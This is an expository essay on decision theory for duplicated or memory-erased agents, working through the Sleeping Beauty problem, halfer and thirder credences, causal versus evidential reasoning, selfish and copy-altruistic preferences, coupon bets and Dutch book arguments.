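# Selfish and copy-altruistic preferences in decisions by duplicated agents

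## Duplicated agents, self-locating credences and four kinds of preference

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and aims. In most textbook problems, the agent knows who she is and what day it is. A smaller literature deals with agents who don't know this. Such an agent may be one of several copies, all in the same state of mind and bound to decide alike, and she cannot tell which one she is. A copy can be a physical duplicate in another room, or the same person on another day if a drug has erased her memory of the day before. What the agent should do depends on how likely she thinks it is that she is one copy rather than another, how she takes into account the fact that the others will choose as she does, and whether she cares what happens to them.

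Suppose two copies sit in separate, identical rooms, and one of them is about to get a chocolate bar. Each thinks "everything to me!" They express their preferences in the same words, but the copy in the left-hand room wants the bar to go to the left and the copy in the right-hand room wants it to go to the right. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives this slogan to his selfish agents and compares them with two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". If "my country" is replaced with the name of each man's country, the two beliefs are no longer the same. The difference comes from indexicals, which are words such as "me", "my" and "now" whose reference depends on who is speaking and when. An agent who wanted only more paperclips in the world, another of Armstrong's examples, would want the same outcome as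 her copy.

### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, credits the name to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday, use a drug to erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this beforehand, and every waking feels the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

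Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, describes a version with no sleeper. In an otherwise empty world, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin and creates two people on heads or one on tails, each in a separate dark room. Everyone it creates knows how the machine works. Armstrong swaps the outcomes to match Sleeping Beauty, so that heads creates one agent and tails creates two.

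Amnesia and duplication differ mainly in how the copies stand to one another. Beauty exists on Sunday. She can think the experiment through, form a plan and resolve to stick to it on waking, whereas the people in the incubator have no predecessor who could have planned for them. Beauty's wakings also belong to one body and one life, so she might well treat a gain on Tuesday as her own. Two strangers fresh from a machine may feel no loyalty to each other at all. (Copying a person who already exists falls in between: both duplicates remember someone who could have planned for them, but from then on they lead separate lives.)

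Armstrong does not assume that even the sleeper cares about herself on other days. He points out that Monday's Beauty would not obviously give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's Beauty, who will not remember her, could have three. He considers the two problems variants of one another that differ in how much the copies care about each other.

### Halfers and thirders

A self-locating credence is a degree of belief about which copy one is, or about which world one is in given that one exists. Halfers hold that Beauty should give heads 1/2 when she wakes. They argue that she gave it 1/2 on Sunday and learns nothing about the coin by waking, since she already knew she would wake at least once. She should then split the other 1/2 evenly between the two wakings that follow tails. Thirders hold that she should give heads 1/3, because about a third of all wakings would follow heads if the researchers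 repeated the experiment many times.

| Waking | Halfer's credence | Thirder's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Elga's second argument for 1/3 doesn't rely on repeating the experiment. If Beauty learned that the coin fell tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails wakings deserve equal credence. Her beliefs should also be the same if the researchers toss the coin only after Monday's waking. In that case, if she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because the fair coin would not yet have been tossed. The heads and tails wakings on Monday therefore deserve equal credence too. All three credences are then equal and must sum to 1, so each is 1/3.

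A standard halfer has to reject the second step, because learning that it is Monday raises her credence in heads to 2/3. In *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*, Yamada also describes double halfers, who keep their credence in heads at 1/2 both before and after learning that it is Monday.

Conitzer (2015) stresses in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that "halfing" and "thirding" are names for methods. These methods can give fractions other than 1/2 and 1/3 in other cases. A thirder multiplies the prior probability of each world by the number of wakings it contains, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A halfer keeps each world's prior probability and divides it among the wakings in that world. With four wakings on tails instead of two, the thirder gives heads a probability of 1/5 and the halfer still gives it 1/2.

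In work on duplicated observers, the halfer's method is called the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were randomly picked from the observers who actually exist in your world. The thirder's method is the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which you reason as if you were randomly picked from all the observers who, for all you know, might exist. Bostrom uses "SIA" only for the step that favours worlds with many observers, so Armstrong's SIA combines Bostrom's SSA and SIA. SSA also requires a choice of reference class, the set of observers you reason as if you were picked from. For Sleeping Beauty, Armstrong includes every Beauty who wakes in the experiment.

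### What the other copies do

A credence alone does not determine which choice to make. Beauty can be almost certain that any other copy will do whatever she does. Their decisions are linked in the sense that they cannot differ, or at least that the copies are justified in assuming they cannot. Randomising does not break this link, since both copies would choose the same probability. Decision theorists disagree about whether Beauty may take the link into account when she decides.

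A causal reasoner, who follows causal decision theory (CDT), counts only what her own act causes and treats the other copies' acts as fixed. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with the usual illustration, Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A powerful predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take that box alone, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The causal reasoner takes both, because her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and, whatever it contains, taking the transparent box as well makes her $1,000 richer.

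An evidential reasoner (EDT) treats her act as evidence of what her copies do, and she counts the results of their acts too. Suppose two identical twins are under arrest, and each can stay silent or testify against the other. In the payoffs Cooper and colleagues use for a variant of this case, both get 3 if both stay silent and 2 if both testify. If only one testifies, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. The evidential reasoner thinks her twin will very likely choose as she does, so she compares 3 with 2 and stays silent. A causal reasoner testifies, because that gives her a higher payoff whatever her twin does.

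Cooper and colleagues stipulate that each sister wants only the best outcome for herself. The evidential twin stays silent because she benefits if her sister is silent too. An agent can be evidential and selfish, or causal and altruistic, because how she takes her copies' acts into account is separate from how much she values their payoffs.

On the ex ante view, we judge an act by whether the agent would have committed to it at some earlier moment, real or imagined. In Newcomb's problem, she would have committed to taking one box. For copies, the ex ante policy is the rule someone would choose for all of them before the coin toss or the copying.

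Conitzer describes a case in which this policy and causal reasoning recommend different actions, even though nobody disputes the credences. Beauty wakes on three days, with no coin involved, and presses Left or Right each time. She earns $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Because she can't tell the days apart, she can expect to press the same button on all of them, so the better policy is Left, which earns $200 rather than $100. If she instead reasons causally and assumes that her other two presses match each other, pressing Right now earns her $300 instead of $200 if both are Left, and $100 instead of nothing if both are Right. She therefore presses Right every time and earns $100.

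Battigalli (1997) reports a general version of this from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein. A decision maker with imperfect memory may not want to carry out the plan that was best in advance when the time comes, even though her preferences over outcomes have not changed. With selfish copies, the preferences can change too. On Sunday, Beauty may care equally about both of her wakings, but at each waking she cares only about that one.

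### Four preferences and the cases in between

Write y₁, …, yₙ for the payoffs of the n copies in a world, and let copy i be the one who is deciding.

| Preference | What copy i wants to be as large as possible |
|---|---|
| Indexically selfish | yᵢ |
| Copy-altruistic, total | y₁ + … + yₙ |
| Copy-altruistic, average | (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n |
| Impersonal goal | G, a measure of how the world goes that mentions no particular copy |

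Only the selfish formula contains an i on its own, so only selfish copies can disagree about which outcome is better. Armstrong further distinguishes physical from psychological selfishness, which differ in how they value a world where only the agent's double exists.

His chocolate example shows how the formulas work. Monday's Beauty can keep one chocolate, for payoffs of 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, or give it up, for payoffs of 0 and 3. If she is selfish, she compares 1 with 0 and keeps it. A copy-altruist who uses the total compares 1 with 3, and one who uses the average compares 1/2 with 3/2, so both give it up. The total and the average always lead to the same choice when the number of copies is fixed. They can lead to different choices when worlds contain different numbers of copies. If each copy gets one chocolate, the total and the average are both 1 in a world with one copy, but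 in a world with two copies the total is 2 and the average is still 1.

Copy-altruism need not extend to anyone other than one's copies. Armstrong's copy-altruist is indifferent between having a chocolate bar herself and letting her copy have it, but would still rather Cinderella went without.

An agent may instead have an impersonal goal, such as raising money for a cause. G is then the total that all the copies pay into the cause, so it can exactly equal the total altruist's sum. But their preferences differ, because the altruist values the money for what it does for each copy who receives it, whereas the agent with the impersonal goal would be content for every copy to be penniless if the cause gained by it.

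Real concern for one's copies might well be partial. Armstrong allows for agents whose preferences mix his pure types, and a single number w, the weight on copies, is enough to describe mixtures of selfishness and total copy-altruism. Copy i then maximises

yᵢ + w × (the sum of the other copies' payoffs).

This reduces to the selfish formula when w = 0 and to the total when w = 1. In the chocolate example, Beauty on Monday compares 1 with 3w and gives up her chocolate if w is above 1/3. No value of w gives the average, which divides by the number of copies. Armstrong also mentions copies who want to harm each other, whose w would have to be negative.

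### The coupon

Armstrong turns Sleeping Beauty into a decision problem by adding a bet. Every time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays 1 if the coin fell tails and nothing if it fell heads. The seller is a mindless machine so that a thoroughgoing altruist doesn't have to consider the seller's profit. Beauty's utility is linear in money, and she can put her winnings directly into any cause she has. Her threshold price is the highest price at which she buys. Because her decisions are linked, if she accepts a price, she buys one losing coupon on heads and two winning coupons on tails.

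If the machine made its offer once, to one person without copies, her threshold price would equal her credence in tails. If that credence is p and the coupon costs x, her expected gain from buying is p(1 − x) − (1 − p)x = p − x, so she buys at any price up to p.

This inference fails once anything besides the coupon affects what she stands to win or lose. Yamada gives an example without copies, in which a government refunds half of every gambler's losses. Losing a one-dollar bet on a fair coin toss then costs only fifty cents, so a sensible gambler will accept the bet for a profit of fifty cents if he wins. Someone who knew the odds he accepted but didn't know about the refund would conclude that he thought he was twice as likely to win as to lose, when he thinks the chances are even.

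A second copy can distort the price in much the same way. Let m be the number of winning coupons that Beauty counts on tails for each losing coupon that she counts on heads. If she reckons only with the coupon in her hand, m is 1. If she also gives some weight to the one her copy buys, m is larger. Her threshold price x then satisfies

x / (1 − x) = m × p / (1 − p).

The price determines the product on the right but not its two factors. A thirder's odds on tails are 2 to 1 and a halfer's are even, so a halfer who doubles m will pay the same price as a thirder who leaves m unchanged. Armstrong makes the point about whole theories, noting that an evidential reasoner who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal reasoner who uses SIA, so her actions reveal neither her credences nor her decision theory. This requires the evidential reasoner to value her copy's winnings, because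 otherwise the news that her copy is also buying would not matter to her.

Computer scientists who work on such problems often specify credences and decision theory together. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes two alternatives to ex ante optimality. One combines a generalised form of double halving with evidential decision theory, and the other uses a generalised form of thirding. The games in the paper have a single player, and all the wakings contribute to one payoff. When each copy has its own payoff, the price also depends on w.

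## How each preference changes the causal and evidential verdicts

At every waking, Beauty can buy Armstrong's coupon, which pays 1 on tails, for a price x. On heads she is the only copy, so buying costs her x whatever her preference and whichever decision theory she follows. On tails there are two copies, and both her preference and her decision theory affect how much she counts as a gain. If P(T) and P(H) are her credences in tails and heads, she buys when

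P(T) × (her gain on tails) > P(H) × x.

A thirder has P(T) = 2/3 and P(H) = 1/3. A halfer has 1/2 for both.

### Threshold prices for the coupon

A selfish Beauty counts only her own coupon, so her gain on tails is 1 − x. If she reasons causally, she ignores the other copy's coupon because she can't affect whether the other copy buys it. If she reasons evidentially, she takes her own purchase as a sign that the other copy is buying too, but she doesn't care about the other copy's money. In both cases her threshold price is her credence in tails, as it would be if she had no copies, so it is 2/3 for a thirder and 1/2 for a halfer.

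Now suppose Beauty is a copy-altruist who wants to maximize the total. If she reasons causally, she treats the other copy's decision as fixed. On tails, her purchase raises the total from 1 − x to 2(1 − x) if the other copy buys, and from 0 to 1 − x if it doesn't. Either way it adds 1 − x, as it does for a selfish Beauty, so the prices are again 2/3 for the thirder and 1/2 for the halfer.

*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post in defence of causal decision theory, applies the same reasoning to a bet on heads. Beauty is a halfer, and her winnings are pooled across days. At each waking she can pay $40 for a bet that returns $100 if the coin fell heads. If she assumes that she also bets on any other day she wakes, she expects to lose $10 overall by betting now and $20 by declining. If she assumes that she doesn't bet on the other day, she expects to gain $10 by betting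 now and nothing by declining. Betting is $10 better on both assumptions, so the causal halfer bets. The evidential halfer expects to make the same choice every time she wakes, so she compares losing $10 by betting with losing nothing by declining, and she declines.

An evidential reasoner who cares about the total counts a gain of 2(1 − x) on tails, because she expects the other copy to buy the coupon if she does. The thirder is indifferent when 2/3 × 2(1 − x) = 1/3 × x, which gives x = 4/5. The halfer's credences are equal, so they cancel and leave 2(1 − x) = x, which gives x = 2/3.

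An average copy-altruist counts the same loss on heads, where there is only one copy, but only half the total on tails. If she reasons causally, her purchase raises the average on tails by (1 − x)/2. The thirder is then indifferent when 2/3 × (1 − x)/2 = 1/3 × x, so her price is 1/2. The halfer is indifferent when (1 − x)/2 = x, so her price is 1/3. The halfer won't pay 40p for what she considers an even chance of £1, because a pound won by one of two copies raises the average by only 50p.

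If the average copy-altruist reasons evidentially, she expects the other copy to buy if she does. Their average gain on tails is then 1 − x, the same as a selfish Beauty's gain, so she will pay up to 2/3 if her credence in tails is 2/3, and up to 1/2 if it is 1/2.

With an impersonal goal, the cause gains the same total that a total copy-altruist counts, so the prices are the same for both preferences. The last column of the table gives the best price to fix for all the copies before the coin toss.

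| Preference | Causal thirder | Causal halfer | Evidential thirder | Evidential halfer | Ex ante optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexically selfish | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | none agreed |
| Copy-altruistic, total | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Copy-altruistic, average | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Impersonal goal | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Excluding the impersonal row, which repeats the total row, five of the twelve combinations give a price of 2/3 and five give 1/2. Someone who saw that Beauty would pay at most 2/3 could therefore tell very little about which combination describes her.

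### Which combinations match the ex ante policy

Before the toss, nobody has self-locating uncertainty, and halfers and thirders both give heads probability 1/2. Someone planning for the copies' total winnings expects 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2 from a policy of buying, so she wants them to buy at any price below 2/3. Someone planning for their average winnings expects 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x, so she wants them to buy at any price below 1/2. Armstrong derives the same two prices. To set a price for selfish copies, a planner would first have to decide whose winnings to count.

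The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both match the plan, for the total and for the average. To match it, Beauty has to give tails extra weight for its second coupon exactly once. The causal thirder does this through her credence, which makes tails twice as likely as heads. The evidential halfer does it by counting the other copy's purchase along with her own. The causal halfer gives tails no extra weight and the evidential thirder gives it extra weight twice, so neither matches the plan.

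These mistakes cost the copies money. At a price of 3/4, an evidential thirder who cares about the total buys, and the copies together lose an average of 1/8 per experiment. At a price of 3/5, a causal halfer refuses, although buying would have earned the copies 1/10 on average. The gap between the two agents' maximum prices widens with the number of copies. With ten wakings on tails, the copies break even on average at a price of 10/11. The evidential thirder multiplies the odds of tails by ten twice and pays up to 100/101, while the causal halfer still pays at most 1/2.

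Conitzer proves a more general result for causal thirders. He calls a game additive if each of Beauty's acts adds a fixed amount to her overall payoff, whatever she does at other wakings, and doesn't affect how often she wakes or what she knows on waking. The coupon game is additive. In every additive game a causal thirder maximises her ex ante expected payoff, whereas a causal halfer sometimes doesn't.

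He also gives an example in which the evidential thirder goes wrong. On heads, Beauty gets 5 for pressing Left. On tails, she gets 2 for pressing Right at each of her two wakings. The other button pays nothing. Always pressing Left earns 5/2 on average and always pressing Right earns 2, so Left is better. The evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she presses Right. She has counted the second tails waking twice, once in her credence of 2/3 and again when she doubles the payoff for pressing Right.

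The causal thirder's position is weaker outside additive games. Cooper and colleagues restate a theorem of Piccione and Rubinstein for problems in which the only linked decisions are those of exact copies who all serve one goal. In these problems, a causal thirder could stick to any ex ante optimal policy, but there may be other policies they could stick to as well.

In Conitzer's three-day game, always pressing Left earns $200 and always pressing Right earns $100. If Beauty can randomise separately at each waking, her best policy is to press Right about 15% of the time, which earns about $221 on average. A causal reasoner who expects to follow this policy has no reason to depart from it, because both buttons then have the same expected payoff. But one who expects to press Right every time also has no reason to change, and she earns only $100.

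The evidential halfer can fail even in an additive game. In Conitzer's example, a coin is equally likely to land heads, tails or on its edge. Beauty wakes once in a red room on heads, once in a blue room on tails, and once in each room if the coin lands on its edge. Pressing Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads or tails, and pressing Right pays 2 at each waking if it landed on its edge. Always pressing Left earns 2 on average, and always pressing Right earns 4/3.

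In the red room, the halfer rules out tails and assigns credence 1/2 each to heads and edge. The two rooms differ only in colour, so she takes pressing Right as strong evidence that she would press Right in the blue room too. She expects 1/2 × 3 = 3/2 from Left and 1/2 × 4 = 2 from Right, so she presses Right. A causal reasoner with the same credences expects 3/2 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left.

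With the coupon, a halfer splits her credence in tails between two wakings, and evidential reasoning makes up for the split by counting both purchases. In the red room she doesn't split her credence in edge, because only one of the two edge wakings happens there, so counting the blue room's payoff as well gives edge too much weight. The match between evidential halfers and the ex ante policy therefore depends on the linked copies all having the same evidence.

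The two successful pairings are close to those Tewolde and colleagues study. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) refers to research on which pairings protect an agent from bets that guarantee a loss.

When each copy cares only about herself, the causal thirder pays up to 2/3 and the evidential halfer only up to 1/2. Armstrong's observation that these two reasoners generally decide alike therefore fails for selfish copies, though it holds for copies who care about the total, the average or impersonal goals. A selfish copy's credence determines the price she will pay, whichever decision theory she uses.

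Conitzer considers a similar Beauty, whom he calls myopic. She receives chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the very near future. In an additive game she need not consider what she does on other days, so he expects her actions to correspond unambiguously to her beliefs. He doubts that this case can teach us much more than versions without decisions. We could tell from her price whether she was a halfer or a thirder, but we would still have to work out which position was right.

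### Partial concern for the copy

Now suppose Beauty cares partly about her copy and gives its payoff a weight w between 0 and 1. If she reasons evidentially, she counts 1 − x for her own coupon on tails and w(1 − x) for her copy's. She is indifferent when P(T)(1 + w)(1 − x) = P(H)x, so her threshold price is

P(T)(1 + w) / (P(T)(1 + w) + P(H)).

The formula gives the selfish prices when w is 0 and the total ones when w is 1. When w is 1/2, the thirder pays up to 3/4 and the halfer up to 3/5. The formula also works for hostile copies. At w = −1, Beauty dislikes her copy's gain as much as she likes her own. Her threshold price is then 0, because the two gains cancel out on tails and she loses what she paid on heads.

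If Beauty reasons causally, her price stays at P(T) for every w. She treats her copy's decision as fixed, so the copy's weighted payoff is the same whether or not she buys a coupon herself. Averaging does lower the causal price, as the table shows, because it discounts Beauty's own winnings as well as her copy's.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's copy

The causal reasoner's choice does depend on w when her act affects her copy directly. Take the two arrested twins again, with the same payoffs, and suppose that they are copies whose decisions cannot differ. The number of copies is the same whatever happens, so halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about. Adding w times the copy's payoff to the agent's own gives:

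| | Copy stays silent | Copy testifies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays silent | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Agent testifies | 5 | 2 + 2w |

The evidential reasoner expects her copy to do what she does, so she compares 3 + 3w with 2 + 2w and stays silent at every w from 0 to 1. Caring about her copy makes the difference between the two outcomes larger but doesn't change which is better.

The causal reasoner considers each of her copy's choices separately. If her copy stays silent, silence is better when 3 + 3w > 5. If her copy testifies, silence is better when 5w > 2 + 2w. Both conditions simplify to w > 2/3, so she doesn't need to predict what her copy will do.

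The 2/3 is a ratio of cost to benefit. Staying silent costs the agent 2 whatever her copy does, since she gets 3 instead of 5 or 0 instead of 2. It also brings her copy 3 either way, since the copy gets 3 instead of 0 or 5 instead of 2. She therefore stays silent if 3w, the value to her of what her copy gains, is greater than the 2 she gives up. (This has nothing to do with the thirder's 2/3, which comes from counting wakings.)

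With other payoffs there may be no single cut-off. Suppose each agent got 1 instead of 2 when both testified. Silence would then be better above w = 2/3 if the copy stayed silent, but above w = 1/4 if the copy testified. Between those values, a causal reasoner would want to do the opposite of whatever she expected her copy to do, which is impossible for two copies who decide alike. She would have to randomise, on the version of causal decision theory that Cooper and colleagues use.

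At w = 1, the entries are 6 and 5 in the first row and 5 and 4 in the second. Silence is better in both columns, so there is no longer a dilemma. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* responds to a reader who thought that anyone playing against herself would obviously cooperate. It replies that if you care about the other player's result, the payoffs are different and you are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

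He then describes a case in which caring about the other prisoner makes no difference. The other prisoner believes his situation is the same as yours, but he will actually receive whatever sentence you get. Testifying shortens your sentence and therefore his, so as a causal reasoner you would testify even if you cared only about him.

The same calculation covers the coupon and the dilemma. Suppose an act changes the agent's own payoff by a and her copy's by b, and she gives her copy's payoff weight w relative to her own. The causal reasoner values the act at a + wb. The evidential reasoner expects her copy to act the same way, so each of them gets a from her own act and b from the other's, and she values the act at (1 + w)(a + b).

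Buying the coupon on tails gives a = 1 − x and b = 0. Its causal value is 1 − x, which does not depend on w. Its evidential value is (1 + w)(1 − x), and the factor 1 + w affects the price because Beauty has to weigh tails against heads, where she has no copy to care about. Staying silent in the dilemma gives a = −2 and b = 3. Its causal value is 3w − 2, which changes sign at w = 2/3, and its evidential value is 1 + w, which is positive at every w from 0 to 1. Greater concern for a copy therefore changes only the evidential verdict on the coupon and only the causal verdict in the dilemma.

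### Carlsmith's deterministic twin

The two decision theories' verdicts on the dilemma differ most at w = 0. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, describes a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and doesn't care about copies of itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, move the copy far away and give both systems identical inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself.

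Cooperating here costs $1,000 and gives the copy $1,000,000, so a causal reasoner would send the million if w were above 1/1000, meaning that it valued a dollar for its copy at more than a tenth of a cent of its own. The disagreement between the two decision theories therefore depends on Carlsmith's stipulation that the system is selfish, since they would agree if it cared even slightly about its copy.

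With no concern for its copy, the causal reasoner takes the thousand. Its choice cannot influence the copy, which is so far away that even a light-speed signal would arrive too late. Whatever the copy does, the reasoner ends up $1,000 richer by taking the money.

Carlsmith thinks this is crazy. Barring a malfunction, the two systems must make the same choice, so either both get a thousand dollars or both get a million. He points out that one twin could make any words it liked appear on the other's distant whiteboard by writing them on its own, and he thinks it controls the other's choice of button in the same sense.

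He considers his argument a direct reason to cooperate, which applies equally before and after the copying. It doesn't rely on what the system would have wanted to commit to beforehand. It also doesn't depend on altruism, since the system cooperates to receive a million dollars itself.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader called Dweomite objects that determinism rules out more than the mixed outcomes. If both twins took the thousand, then given their program and inputs, they could not have done anything else, so "if you had cooperated" assumes a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including both that the copy would have cooperated too and that it would still have taken the thousand.

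This objection is a problem for Carlsmith's talk of what is possible, but it is equally a problem for the causal reasoner, who relies on the claim that the copy would still have taken the thousand. The evidential reasoner is better placed to answer it. Before choosing, the system doesn't know what its program will do, and it can ask how much money to expect supposing it cooperates. This requires only a strong correlation between the two choices, not certainty that they match.

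The best reply for the causal side comes from a clone case in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. You and your clone each have a closed box, and you care only about yourself. A coin toss has determined whether both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. If you open your box, you get $60 if it is full and pay $40 if it is empty. You also pay $40 if your clone opens an empty box. If you both open your boxes, you expect to lose $10, and if neither of you does, you lose nothing. But whatever your clone does, you expect to be $10 better off if you open yours.

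The post recommends opening the box and argues that evidential reasoners' better results don't count against this. They do well because their clones are also evidential reasoners and leave their boxes closed. A causal reasoner with such a partner would open her box and expect to gain $10, more than the evidential reasoner gets. On this view, the causal reasoner makes the best choice available to her but is unlucky to be playing against someone who reasons as she does. The post compares her position to Newcomb's problem.

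This explains why pairs of evidential reasoners do better, but it doesn't help a causal reasoner playing against her own copy. She can't have a partner who leaves the box closed while she opens hers, so she can never get the $10 gain. Causalists accept this but reply that she can't make her copy leave its box closed either. Both sides agree about the payoffs, the credences and the players' selfishness. They disagree about whether a selfish agent should compare the results she and her copy could reach together, or consider only what her own act would add, taking her copy's act as given.

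## The betting case for thirders and its assumption of shared winnings

Thirders who argue from bets hold that Beauty first works out how likely heads is and then bets at the odds her credence makes fair. If a credence would lead her to lose money however the coin falls, they conclude that the credence is wrong. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. It is diachronic if the bookie offers the bets at different times.

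Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, admitted that the argument for 1/2 looks stronger at first sight, but offered a diachronic Dutch book in favour of 1/3. In a version with smaller stakes, a bookie offers Beauty a bet on Sunday that wins her 1.5 on tails and loses her 1.5 on heads. Each time she wakes, he offers her an even bet of 1 on heads. A halfer thinks all of these bets are fair, and would want them if each came with a tiny bonus.

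If the coin lands heads, the halfer loses 1.5 on the Sunday bet and wins 1 at her only waking. If it lands tails, she wins 1.5 on the Sunday bet and loses 1 at each of two wakings. She loses 0.5 overall either way. A thirder would also accept the Sunday bet, because everyone gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the toss. But on waking, the thirder expects 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1 = −1/3 from betting on heads, so she declines.

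A bookie might try the same trick on the thirder, since her credence also changes between Sunday and Monday. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) discusses a Dutch book of this kind by Joseph Halpern. On Sunday, Beauty bets 1.5 on heads at even odds. On Monday, the bookie offers her a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 2 on heads, which is fair by a thirder's credences. If she takes one of each, she loses 0.5 whichever way the coin falls.

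If the bookie repeats his Monday offer on Tuesday, Beauty wins another 1 on tails and comes out 0.5 ahead. If he doesn't, and Beauty knows his plan, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so she goes back to giving heads a probability of 1/2 and refuses. He can only be sure of his profit by misleading her, and Briggs doesn't count a set of bets as a Dutch book unless someone who knew exactly how the betting worked would be tempted by it. Hitchcock's book passes this test because his bookie goes to sleep alongside Beauty, takes the same drug and wakes when she does, so he has to make the same offer at every waking.

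### Briggs's two safe combinations

Hitchcock's Dutch book assumes that a halfer will accept a bet at even odds when she wakes, but only a causal halfer will. Frank Arntzenius had already pointed out that an evidential halfer would decline the bet, because she counts the loss at both tails wakings.

Briggs proved in a 2010 article that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books. Briggs assumes that Beauty bets the same way at all wakings she can't tell apart, that her accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin, and that the bet has no effects besides its payoff.

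Take a world with N wakings in which a bet pays X each time. As with the coupon, the causal thirder puts the factor N into her credence and the evidential halfer puts it into the payoff, so both accept a bet exactly when the sum, over all worlds, of

prior probability × N × X

is positive. Now imagine someone who never loses her memory and bets only once in each world, for the whole amount N × X. She would accept under the same condition. As long as her credences obey the probability calculus and she updates them in the standard way, nobody can make a Dutch book against her, by an older theorem of Paul Teller's. Since Beauty's bets bring in the same totals as this person's, nobody can make one against Beauty either.

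Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. This result is weaker than the one Hitchcock wanted, because betting losses rule out only combinations of a credence and a decision theory. They support a credence of 1/3 only for someone who already accepts causal decision theory.

A second test in the thesis scores Beauty on accuracy instead of money. Suppose she gives heads a credence of h and her penalty at each waking is the square of her error, which is (1 − h)² on heads and h² on tails. If we add up the penalties from every waking, the expected total is 1/2 × (1 − h)² + 1/2 × 2h², which is lowest at h = 1/3. If we average the penalties within each world, the factor of 2 disappears and the best value is h = 1/2. Briggs argues that causal reasoners should care about the total and evidential reasoners about the average.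 Copy-altruists face the same choice between totals and averages when the stakes are money. A copy who cared only about her own accuracy would have no obvious reason to minimise either.

### Blaming something other than the credence

Several philosophers think the causal halfer's loss is no evidence about her credence. Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When betting odds and credences come apart*, argue that someone who thinks a claim has probability 1/2 should accept even odds on it only under certain conditions. They deny that Beauty's credences should track her fair betting odds. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find this criticism unconvincing, although they have their own serious worries about Hitchcock's argument.

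*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* accepts that the causal halfer will lose money for certain but denies that this makes her irrational. Suppose it were rational for her to decline the bet, which costs $40 and returns $100 on heads. She would then know that she also declines at any other waking, so a single bet now would gain her $60 on heads and lose her $40 on tails. Its expected profit would be $10, so she ought to accept it. The position is consistent, but anyone who holds it can no longer use bets to find the right credence, because a sure loss doesn't count against a credence.

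Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, keeps the credence of 1/2 and blames causal decision theory for the Dutch book. According to Zhang, the theory normally applies when the relevant facts are already settled, as in Newcomb's problem, whereas on Monday Beauty has not yet made her Tuesday choice. But a causal reasoner considers whether her act influences the other choice, and after the drug Monday's act has no influence on Tuesday's. Zhang also says that Beauty could escape by refusing to take part in the experiment once she heard about the bets. But anyone can escape a Dutch book by refusing to play, and the causal halfer's problem is that her own reasoning recommends each bet when it is offered.

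Zhang's third point is better. If tails leads to a hundred wakings, a causal halfer who accepts the bet each time loses 100 instead of 2, while an evidential halfer can refuse the bet regardless of the number of wakings. A thirder would agree that the causal halfer's result is absurd, but would blame the halfer's credence of 1/2.

### Giving each waking its own account

All of these disputes assume that Beauty's gains and losses go into one account. Suppose instead that Beauty on Sunday and Beauty at each waking have separate accounts, and that each cares only about her own. The bets in Hitchcock's book then work out as follows.

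| Account | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Monday | +1 | −1 |
| Tuesday | no waking | −1 |
| All accounts together | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Only the bottom row shows a loss on both heads and tails, and that row doesn't show the result for any one of the three Beauties. Tuesday's Beauty does lose whenever she exists, but that is because she exists only on tails. She would lose any bet on heads and win any bet on tails, but she can't exploit this because she doesn't know which day it is.

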